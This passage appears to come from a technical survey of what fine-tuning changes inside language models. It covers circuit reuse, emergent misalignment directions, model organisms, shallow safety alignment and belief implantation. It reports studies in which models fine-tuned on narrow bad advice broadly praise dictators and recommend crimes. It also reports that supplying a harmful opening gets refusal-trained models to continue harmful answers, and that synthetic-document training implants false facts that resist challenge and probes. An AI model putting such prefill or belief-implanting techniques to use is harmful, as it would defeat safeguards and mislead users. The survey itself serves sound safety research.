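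In Prakash and colleagues' study of entity tracking, by contrast, the old circuit still worked after fine-tuning. The arithmetic researchers say this is because earlier studies chose tasks the model already did well, which left training little to build. That is plausible, and Jain and colleagues' results support it, since their models' starting ability affected what they learned. But the entity-tracking and arithmetic studies also counted different things. Prakash and colleagues looked for the same heads, and the arithmetic study also found that most components stayed in the circuit. The disagreement is about connections, and resolving it would require applying a single method to both kinds of task.

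### Finding new facts by moving weights

When a model learns invented facts, the function is certainly new. If researchers make up a film and pair two actors at random, no prompt can get the starting model to produce that pairing, except by luck or by stating it.

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, taught four small open models about 1,000 such films. They tested each model with prompts like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and counted an answer as correct if the co-star's first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They developed dynamic weight grafting to find where the new facts were, and the 2026 version of the paper is titled *Dynamic Weight Grafting* after this method.

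The method runs the starting model on a prompt one token at a time. At chosen tokens, it swaps in chosen weights from the fine-tuned model:

θ_c(t) = fine-tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1, and starting weights if γ_c(t) = 0

Here c is a component, t is a token position and γ is the researcher's list of swaps. Cross-model activation patching copies a component's output, whereas a grafted component computes its output from the input it receives in the mixed model. Grafting therefore tests more directly what the component's own weights can do.

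Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy in all four models. Using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none. Either place could also be enough by itself for some facts:

- With fine-tuned weights only at the name, GPT-2 XL found the co-star 28% of the time. The model must have attached information about the co-star to the name, and the starting model's own weights then retrieved it at the last token.
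- With fine-tuned weights only at the last token, Gemma found the co-star 53% of the time. Here the starting weights had processed the name, so the new information came in at the end.

One trained fact can therefore have two partly redundant routes, and one of them relies on retrieval machinery that existed before fine-tuning.

Nief and colleagues also tried to separate the facts from the skill of answering this type of question. They combined attention weights from a model trained on other film facts with attention output matrices and MLPs from a model trained on the tested facts. They put this combination into the later layers of the starting model at the last token, and also used the attention weights from the first model at the actor's name. This reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. The attention weights had never been trained on the tested facts, so at least part of the lookup is shared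 between facts, while the facts are largely in the output matrices and MLPs.

The researchers located these components but did not work out what they compute. Gentler fine-tuning also made each route weaker by itself, so the figures may not apply to models trained more carefully. Still, the experiment shows that much of the circuit behind an entirely new function can predate fine-tuning.

### Why failure to elicit an ability is weak evidence

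If a starting model shows an ability under some prompt, it already had that ability. If no tested prompt reveals it, the ability may be absent, the model may have the parts but not the connection between them, or the whole circuit may be there and the tester hasn't found a prompt that uses it.

The tester may also have made too few attempts. *KARL* (2026), a report on training search agents by reinforcement learning, sorted training questions by whether the starting model solved them in 16 attempts. After training, the model solved some of the questions it had never solved before, which *KARL* calls direct evidence of expanded capabilities. But a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Out of 1,000 such questions, about 440 would look unsolved, and the same untrained model would solve about 250 of those in another 16 attempts. Zero successes in 16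 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 17%. *KARL* also checks whether the best result improves at every number of attempts, which is a better test, though no finite number of attempts can rule out a rare success.

More attempts won't help if the prompt has the wrong form. Jain and colleagues constructed such a case. They pretrained a model with three markers that could prompt it to count a's, one of which could also prompt it to count other letters. They then used that shared marker to fine-tune the model to count b's. Afterwards the model failed to count a's when the prompt used the shared marker, but counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided pretraining had included enough counting of b's.

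A model can also have the parts of an ability without ever producing a full solution. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) measures the parts and the full solutions separately, and argues that it makes little sense to ask in general whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities. In its synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning helped only models that already reached a correct solution some of the time, and mastering the individual steps was not enough. Supervised training on combined steps produced the first successes, which reinforcement learning could then improve on a great deal. The starting model's failures alone would not have shown whether it lacked the steps or only the ability to combine them.

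### What would establish that a circuit is new

It is much easier to tell what is new when researchers control pretraining. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) pretrains a transformer from scratch on single rewriting steps, then uses reinforcement learning on a task that rewards shorter routes. A program can check every step against the rules, so the researchers can see whether a later strategy is a valid combination of old steps or an invalid jump. This can show that a strategy is new, but finding the circuit behind it would still require looking inside the model.

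When a model's pretraining data is unknown, an investigator with access to the weights should first find the circuit in the fine-tuned model and intervene on it to show that it causes the behaviour. The investigator should then give the same components in the starting model the inputs they receive in the fine-tuned one. If those components produce the right output, the circuit already existed, and fine-tuning only changed its inputs.

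If they don't, the investigator can copy the fine-tuned weights for just those components into the starting model, while still supplying the right inputs, and can restore those components' starting weights in the fine-tuned model. A new computation in those components should appear after the copying and disappear after the restoration. Swapping the same number of weights in other components should have much less effect. A failed transfer would be harder to interpret, because weights from two models may not work well together.

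In the arithmetic example, the starting model's multiplying components would return 720 if the investigator supplied 16 and 45, so they are old. Grafting in only the weights that bring them the result of the subtraction would let the starting model answer the whole problem. Fine-tuning therefore built a new connection between old components, a description that is more informative than calling the circuit "new" or "not new".

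## Whether separate training runs reach the same mechanism

If separate fine-tunes of one model nearly always converged on the same mechanism, behaviour would be a fair guide to that mechanism. Researchers could work it out once in an open-weight model, and a customer who saw the same behaviour in a similar closed model could assume it had the same cause. The recurrent networks that He and colleagues studied ended up with circuits of different sizes, but fine-tunes of one model share a starting point, so they are more likely to converge.

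The mechanisms of two fine-tuned models can match in location, direction or causal role. They match in location if the behaviour depends on the same components in both models, and in direction if training moved both models' activations in the same direction. They match in causal role if a component from one model can replace its counterpart in the other without changing the behaviour. Most studies measure only one or two of these.

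### Emergent misalignment and a shared direction

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect mostly disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Other researchers later produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

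These models are useful for studying convergence because different training data lead to similar misbehaviour. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared average activations within each of several such models to extract a "misalignment direction". *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Nadaf found similar agreement in three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one for each kind of bad advice. They scored 0.90 on an index of the extent to which training had shifted their activations the same way, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

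Nadaf's explanation is that the starting model already represents what kind of person is speaking, and each fine-tune uses this representation. To find it, Nadaf gave the starting model identical replies after system prompts describing either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how the activations differed. Adding the resulting directions to the starting model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice in its training data, so the removal may have prevented it from learning that behaviour at all, not just from generalising it. Removing the directions from a model that had already been fine-tuned eliminated only 36% of its misaligned answers. The rest may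 depend on other mechanisms, or removing the directions after training may be a weaker intervention.

Li and colleagues found that the agreement between directions depends on the training data. They extracted directions from models trained on several other datasets, including unpopular aesthetic preferences and versions of the advice rewritten as code. The table gives the average cosine similarity across layers.

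| Starting model | Training data compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
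| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Format seems to have mattered more than subject. Training on medical advice and training on taste in music produced more similar directions than training on the same medical advice in two formats. Nadaf's three models had all trained on advice, so their close agreement doesn't conflict with this.

Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.3%. Removing an irrelevant direction should have made little difference. A comparison with random directions would help show whether the insecure-code direction normally suppresses misaligned answers in the medical model or whether removing it did more general damage.

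However, the models in this study did not behave alike. Changing the data's format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, so some of the difference in direction may reflect a difference in behaviour. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model misbehaved most on prompts that the starting model had represented as similar to the training data. Models trained on different data should therefore fail on different prompts, and a customer could discover this by asking enough questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that seemingly minor properties of the data strongly affected the behaviour.

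### The same attention heads in three models

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for components shared by versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned separately on the medical, financial and sports data. They calculated a misalignment direction for each model from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the starting model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards that direction.

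Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001. But the medical model wrote all the answers used to calculate the directions, which could have made the rankings more alike. Haseeb and Tahir also report no ranking for a harmless fine-tune, so these heads might rank highly after any training on advice.

To test whether these heads cause the behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the starting model's outputs while the model wrote its answers. They used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

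| Fine-tuned model | Unchanged | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Restoring the top heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models, but only 41% in the medical model. The top heads did better than the random ones there by 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 20.2. The medical model may therefore rely more on other components, though nine prompts are too few to be sure. The sets of five heads also differed between models, and the researchers did not test restoring only the three shared heads.

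One experiment tested whether the shared heads were interchangeable, using fixed answers instead of new ones. It measured how much each model preferred a bad answer to a good one when the outputs of its three heads were replaced, first with the starting model's and then with another fine-tune's. A score of 1 means that the other fine-tune's heads affected this preference as much as the model's own did. Five of the six transfers averaged between 0.83 and 1.19. The sixth, from the medical model to the finance model, averaged 0.59. Scores on individual prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73.

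These transfers are good evidence that separate fine-tunes can at least partly share a causal role. But Haseeb and Tahir trained only one model on each dataset, all with the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), so their results can't show how much two runs on the same data would differ.

### The same trait from seven training methods

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait so that they can test methods on it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the training method affects how easily researchers can find the trait from inside the model. They used three harmless traits: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained versions of two small chat models,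 OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, using these methods:

- **Integrated DPO** repeats the preference-training stage that helped turn OLMo into a chat model, with some of the data changed to include the trait.
- **Post-hoc DPO** trains the finished chat model on new preference pairs that favour the trait.
- **Transcript distillation** is supervised fine-tuning on chat replies that show the trait.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** is supervised fine-tuning on invented news articles, advertisements and other documents that have the trait built into them.

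The researchers ran every method except integrated DPO both with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes seven methods in all.

They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each trait were about equally strong. On 435 new prompts about the relevant subject, nearly all versions came within 6 percentage points of the integrated DPO version. On other subjects, the trait appeared in at most 1% of replies. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents because another language model could too often guess the OLMo versions' trait from ordinary replies. The table shows how often the remaining OLMo models displayed each trait, in per cent.

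| Trait | Before training | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2 | 23.4 | 30.6 |
| Italian food | 3.0 | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Submarines | 20.7 | 74.9 | 80.5 |

The versions match less closely on Italian food than they appear to. Training added 6.2 points in the weakest version and 11.5 in the strongest, so the strongest had learned the preference almost twice as well.

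Szablewski and colleagues then tried to find the traits with four methods. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering exaggerates what training changed by adding the average difference between the trained and original models' activations. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activation differences into words. For the oracle and steering, a language model that didn't know the trait guessed it from the results.

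The oracle identified the trait 41.1% of the time across the directly trained models, but only 10.8% in the integrated DPO versions. These versions were the hardest or second hardest to interpret with the oracle and steering in essentially every comparison. The ranking of the other training methods by difficulty depended on the trait, the starting model and the interpretability method. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons of OLMo models, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

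The researchers also trained 96 "student" models on replies from models that already showed a trait, always using Gemma to teach OLMo or OLMo to teach Gemma. Students of the trained models showed the traits about as often as their teachers, but the oracle identified the trait in them only 16.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 28.9% when the teacher had been trained on transcripts, 21.7% when it had been trained on documents and 5.6% when it had been trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data leave traces of their unnatural style, which the students don't pick up from the teachers' more ordinary replies.

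Chance differences between runs probably don't explain these results. The researchers trained each OLMo cake model three times with the data in different orders, and the interpretability scores were similar across runs. However, the cake facts were hard to find in most versions, so the scores had little room to vary.

The results measure how visible a trace training left in ordinary text, so they don't establish that the seven training methods produced seven mechanisms. The oracle read activations from prompts that did not trigger the trait, and the steering tests also used unrelated prompts. Two models could use the same circuit to bring up submarines and still differ in these traces. The differences also depend on how the activations are compared. When the oracle read the Italian-food models' activations directly, its accuracy was about the same for every version, but it varied greatly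 when the researchers first subtracted the original model's activations. Still, few other studies have matched behaviour so deliberately, and this one shows that large internal differences can remain when behaviour is similar.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Studies that compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning often examine circuits directly. The circuits seem to diverge clearly, but the models usually differ in performance too.

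Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, came close to a fair comparison. They used supervised training and reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same collection of maths problems, and searched for each copy's circuit every 100 steps. Supervised training added many new attention heads to the circuit, about half of them by step 100, and most remained at the end. Reinforcement learning added fewer, and many soon dropped out. The two final sets of new heads had limited overlap.

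But the supervised model had become worse at maths, with more newly failed problems than newly solved ones, while reinforcement learning improved some scores at some checkpoints. The heads may differ because only one model learned something useful. The search also relied on the words that typically open each kind of model's answers, so it could have included a head in the circuit because that head affects how an answer begins.

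Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. After reinforcement learning, the model's circuit still contained 68% of the heads in the starting model's circuit, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. These circuits contain about half of the model's 576 heads, so much of the overlap could be chance. Random sets of the same sizes would include 51% and 46% of the starting circuit's heads, respectively, so the supervised result is only slightly above chance.

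The two models also weren't equally good at the task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues compared them within broad bands, such as 50% to 65% accuracy, and concluded that reinforcement learning produced smaller gains. The methods section says reinforcement learning continued from the supervised run, but the plotted results show both runs starting from the original circuit. If reinforcement learning did continue from the supervised run, the study did not compare separate training runs from the same starting model.

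The gap in performance can be much larger. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), the standard dense models scored about 59% after supervised fine-tuning and 94% after reinforcement learning, averaged over three seeds. Any difference between their circuits could exist only because the supervised models fail at the task more often.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem by analysing only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, in answers of similar length. It covered four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. In the three pairs where the second model had received further reinforcement learning, signals between components generally strengthened and spread more evenly across connections. In the fourth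 pair, where the further training was DPO, the signals did not consistently strengthen. Training can therefore change a model's internal activity even on questions it could already answer. But each second model was built from the first, so this is not evidence that separate runs diverge. Each model also processed its own answers, so differences in wording may account for part of the change.

Features may differ less than circuits. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared a supervised model and a reinforcement learning model with the model both started from. Each shared most of its features with the starting model, and they differed mainly in the small minority of features specific to one model.

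### How location, direction and causal role come apart

Studies should specify which kind of similarity they measure, as the evidence from weights shows. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, Balashov (2025) reports that the sets of weights changed by two reinforcement learning runs with different seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 20% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that two independently trained models' updates to the same layer were nearly at right angles, and concluded that such models reinforce different circuits for the same task.

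The two findings are compatible, since training can change the same weights in different ways. The conclusion about circuits doesn't follow, however. Suppose that two rank-1 updates to the same matrix are

ΔW₁ = b a₁ᵀ and ΔW₂ = b a₂ᵀ

where a₁ and a₂ are at right angles. The updates are then at right angles too, because their inner product is (b·b)(a₁·a₂) = 0. But for an input z, the first adds b(a₁·z) to the layer's output and the second adds b(a₂·z), so both write in the direction b. If a₁·z equals a₂·z on every input that occurs in practice, the two updates have exactly the same effect.

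Models that agree in location or direction can also differ in the causal role of what they share. In Haseeb and Tahir's study, the medical and finance models shared three of their top five heads, but restoring the top five seemed to have much less effect in the medical model. Nadaf's three models shifted in nearly the same direction, yet removing the related directions from a finished model left about two thirds of its misaligned answers.

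The evidence for convergence is strongest where the training was most alike. In emergent misalignment studies, the models that converged had mostly been trained by supervised fine-tuning on bad advice in the same format. When Li and colleagues changed the format, the directions were much less similar, and when Szablewski and colleagues changed the training method, traits became easier or harder to find. Another study compares refusal trained by three methods (see the section on robustness).

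A customer who knows exactly how a closed model was fine-tuned could therefore repeat the training on an open-weight model, examine the result and make a reasonable guess about the closed one. An auditor who knows only how the model behaves has much less evidence for such a guess. Even the customer's guess is reasonable only if the two starting models have similar features, and changing the starting model sometimes changed the results in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

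### What a matched experiment needs

A better experiment would train several copies of one starting model with each method, varying the seed and the order of the data. Otherwise, ordinary variation between runs could look like an effect of the method. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes that studies usually compare one starting model with one trained model. Even behaviour can vary noticeably between runs. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model trained with identical data and settings could score from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

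The repeated runs provide a baseline. Let S_within be the average similarity between runs of the same method and S_between the average similarity between runs of different methods. The effect of the method is then

G = S_within − S_between

Li and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.77 between medical and financial advice. If two medical runs scored 0.80 when compared with each other, 0.77 would mean almost complete agreement, but if they scored 0.97, it would mean a real difference.

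A permutation test would measure how often randomly relabelling the runs gives a G at least as large as the observed value. With three runs per method, there are ten ways to divide the six runs into two equal groups, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10. Four runs per method allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.03.

The researchers would also need to match behaviour on prompts that resemble the training data, new prompts that ought to trigger the behaviour, unrelated prompts and tests of general ability. They should compare how much training changed each score, since the Italian-food models reached similar final rates after quite different gains. If models learn faster with one method, the researchers can compare checkpoints with equal performance instead of the final models.

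Researchers should run all the models on the same text, including text that triggers the behaviour, and measure location, direction and causal role separately. A harmless fine-tune in the same format would show which changes come from the format alone. To test causal role, they could transplant a component's activations between runs of the same training method and between runs of different methods. If both kinds of transplant preserve the behaviour equally well, the component probably has the same role under either method. If only transplants within a method work, the methods have probably led to different mechanisms, or at least different ways of representing the same information.

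## Depth: how far into a response and a belief the change reaches

Researchers use "depth" in two senses for how far a trained change extends. Response depth is about whether training changed only the opening tokens of a reply or the later ones too. Belief depth is about whether a model merely repeats a fact it was taught or also relies on it in other tasks and defends it when challenged.

Neither kind of depth implies the other. Suppose someone trains a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. When it writes a recipe, its next-token probabilities may match the starting model's for sixty tokens and then differ sharply at the oven temperature. This could happen whether the model had only memorised the number or would also use it to estimate a bakery's energy bill. Training can also change every token of a refusal without teaching the model any new fact.

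### Measuring divergence token by token

To measure response depth, researchers run the starting and tuned models on the same reply and compare their predictions at each position. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to be safer, writes the average for position k as

D(k) = mean over (x, y) of KL(P(· | x, y before k) ‖ Q(· | x, y before k))

Here x is a prompt, y is a fixed reply, P is the tuned model and Q is the starting model. The KL divergence is zero if each token has the same probability under both models. If the tuned model gives "I" a probability of 0.96 and the starting model gives it 0.02, the divergence is about 3.6. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, it is about 0.02. Both calculations treat all other tokens as one.

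The best-known result comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on those answers. The two versions of each model diverged much more on the first few tokens than on later ones.

A change to the opening can be enough because refusals begin in standard ways and the pretrained models could already continue them. The Llama chat model began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. When the researchers started the pretrained models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let them continue, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

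The Llama chat model gave no harmful replies in the ordinary test. But when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example replies don't normally begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it can't be rewarded for recovering from one. To test this, they trained the Llama chat model further on 256 harmful requests, placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal in about half the cases. The rate of harmful continuations fell to 2.8% when five tokens were supplied and to 4.5% when 40 were. The model also diverged more from the pretrained model at later token positions than it had before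 this training.

Shallow change therefore results from particular training and is not a general property of fine-tuning. *SAVeR²* reports high divergence throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, but little on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond. The divergence between the model's aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

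### A theorem about later tokens

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training might have little effect on later tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, and one with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01. If the pretrained model can already complete a refusal after "I cannot", training on the later tokens changes it little.

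They call the underlying property autoregressive consistency. A model has it on a set of replies if, beyond some position t_c, it gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. The argument then has three steps:

1. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits barely change the probabilities. The matrix of derivatives that links them has a norm below √(2ε).
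2. If the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights have a norm of at most C, the derivatives of the late-token probabilities have a norm below C√(2ε). Late tokens therefore contribute little to the first update, under either supervised fine-tuning or DPO.
3. That update changes the late probabilities only slightly, so the property still holds with a slightly larger ε, and the argument applies again to the next update.

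Lyu and colleagues' formula for the growth of ε implies that, after K updates,

√ε_K ≤ √ε₀ + αηGK

where η is the learning rate, G is an upper bound on the size of the loss gradient, and α depends on C and on a bound on the second derivatives. For a fixed K, a small enough η keeps the late-token probabilities as close to the starting model's as required.

The theorem covers only training that moves the weights a short distance, because the product ηGK limits their total movement. It also assumes that training changes the early tokens enough to produce refusals, and proves only that the late tokens stay similar.

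Real models also don't meet the near-certainty condition. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues describe a probability of about 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, but with ε at 0.5, √(2ε) is 1, which is no tighter than a bound that holds for any set of probabilities. They accept that their measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect weaker training on later tokens, not as proof that they stay the same.

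If the cause is a model's tendency to continue what it has begun, harmful text should be able to redirect a reply from the middle as well as from the start. To test this, the researchers inserted a harmful span at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. The table shows what percentage of continuations were harmful after Llama-2-7B-Chat was further trained in three different ways.

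| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Span inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Span inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after an inserted span | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training on harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues recommend, helped a good deal against inserted spans, but the protection was clearly incomplete. A measurement of response depth therefore applies mainly to the kind of text used in the measurement.

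### Suppression at later positions

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured how much less probable training made each token of an unsafe reply:

δ(t) = log Q(y_t | x, y before t) − log P(y_t | x, y before t)

The experiments began with versions of three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters that had no built-in refusals. The curriculum method sorts preference pairs from easy to hard, trains on them in three stages with DPO, and replaces the reference model with the latest version after each stage. Averaged over positions 20 to 100 and over the three models, δ was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the curriculum. In natural logarithms, this means unsafe tokens became about 27 times less probable with standard DPO and about 8,100 times less probable with the curriculum.

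The 3.3 shows that even standard DPO changed the later tokens a lot. Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers DPO, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed here. The most likely ones are the near-certainty condition and the assumption that the weights move only a short distance in total.

The curriculum also doesn't seem to have moved the suppression towards later tokens. Total suppression over the reply roughly tripled, and suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7 times, so the change became stronger almost everywhere. One plausible reason is that a new reference model resets the gap in DPO's loss to zero, so training again pushes the model as hard as it did at the start.

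When one unsafe wording becomes less likely, the model might now refuse, or it might give similar advice in other words. The model's continuations are more direct evidence of which it does. After a supplied harmful opening, the curriculum reduced harmful replies from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 41.6% to 29.1% in LLaMA-3-8B. This is a real improvement, but token probabilities fell much more and so overstate it.

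### Few tokens does not mean few layers

We can't tell how many layers a change involves, or which ones, from the number of tokens it affects. Every layer contributes to every token, so a change in the opening of a reply can come from any layer, and a constant shift at the output matrix can affect the whole reply.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, standard DPO and the curriculum both trained rank-16 adapters on the same attention matrices, but suppression at later tokens differed almost threefold.

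Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the layers that matter by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. They tested two pairs of models on 30 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks, choosing requests that only the safety-trained model refused, so a perfect transfer would give 30 refusals per benchmark.

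| Weights copied | RealSafe-R1-7B: refusals on the three benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B safety fine-tune: refusals on the three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention, all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| MLPs, all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

The last five layers did little or nothing by themselves. When Zong and colleagues instead added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, always choosing the block that helped most, they picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. These models have 28 and 32 layers, so the block is well before the output. However, adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so a block that fails alone may still matter in combination. They didn't measure response depth, so their results show where refusal weights are but not whether those models' refusals are shallow.

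Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations between the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B and also found the largest effect in the middle layers. This evidence is weaker because it comes from one pair of models and 80 pairs of replies. The small effect of the late layers is also odd, since replacing the whole output of the last layer should nearly reproduce the chat model. In their survey *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss the idea that safety training changes behaviour without fully changing the underlying representations, and sensibly treat it as a hypothesis about particular models.

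### Measuring response depth from outside

A customer of a fine-tuning service can often measure response depth. Kumar and colleagues' δ needs only the log-probability each model gives each token of a supplied reply. The full KL divergence needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so a customer can only approximate it if the service returns just the top few. Both measures also need the model as it was before the training being measured, so a customer who began with a closed chat model can't measure how deep the developer's earlier safety training went.

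If a service doesn't return log-probabilities but lets customers write the start of the model's reply, they can supply harmful openings of different lengths and read how the model continues. If it offers neither, customers can learn little about response depth from ordinary replies, because a refusal from the first word doesn't show how the model would continue after a different opening.

Unlike either method, activations can show that a model still has the information needed to recognise an answer as harmful while it continues that answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupts a harmful reply, inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and reads the activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart at these tokens as the reply went on, and the difference was much clearer there than at the reply's last token.

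### Three ways to implant a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted. They wrote a description of several paragraphs for each of 24 false facts, setting out a world in which it was true, and used three methods to implant the facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time:

- **Prompting:** Another language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. This needs only query access.
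- **Editing:** They split the description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit, a method that calculates a targeted change to the model's weights for each claim. This needs weight access.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** They trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. A fine-tuning customer could try something similar if the service accepted documents as training examples.

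The facts varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were false versions of earlier events. A third group were plausible-sounding technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The last group, which included gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

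To measure generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on a fact without stating it. For the cake fact, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial kitchen or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To measure resistance to challenge, they told the model it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

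Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, measured internal representation. The standard probe learned to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false.

The adversarial probe was a stricter test, run on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 that they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the facts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each fact. Including implanted true facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising implanted material.

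| Measure | Prompting | Editing | Synthetic documents | Access needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Mostly passed | Failed | Mostly passed | Queries |
| Resistance to challenge | Failed | Failed | Passed for most facts | Queries |
| Standard truth probe | Mostly passed | Did poorly | Mostly passed | Activations |
| Adversarial probe | Failed | Failed | Passed only for the most plausible facts | Activations |

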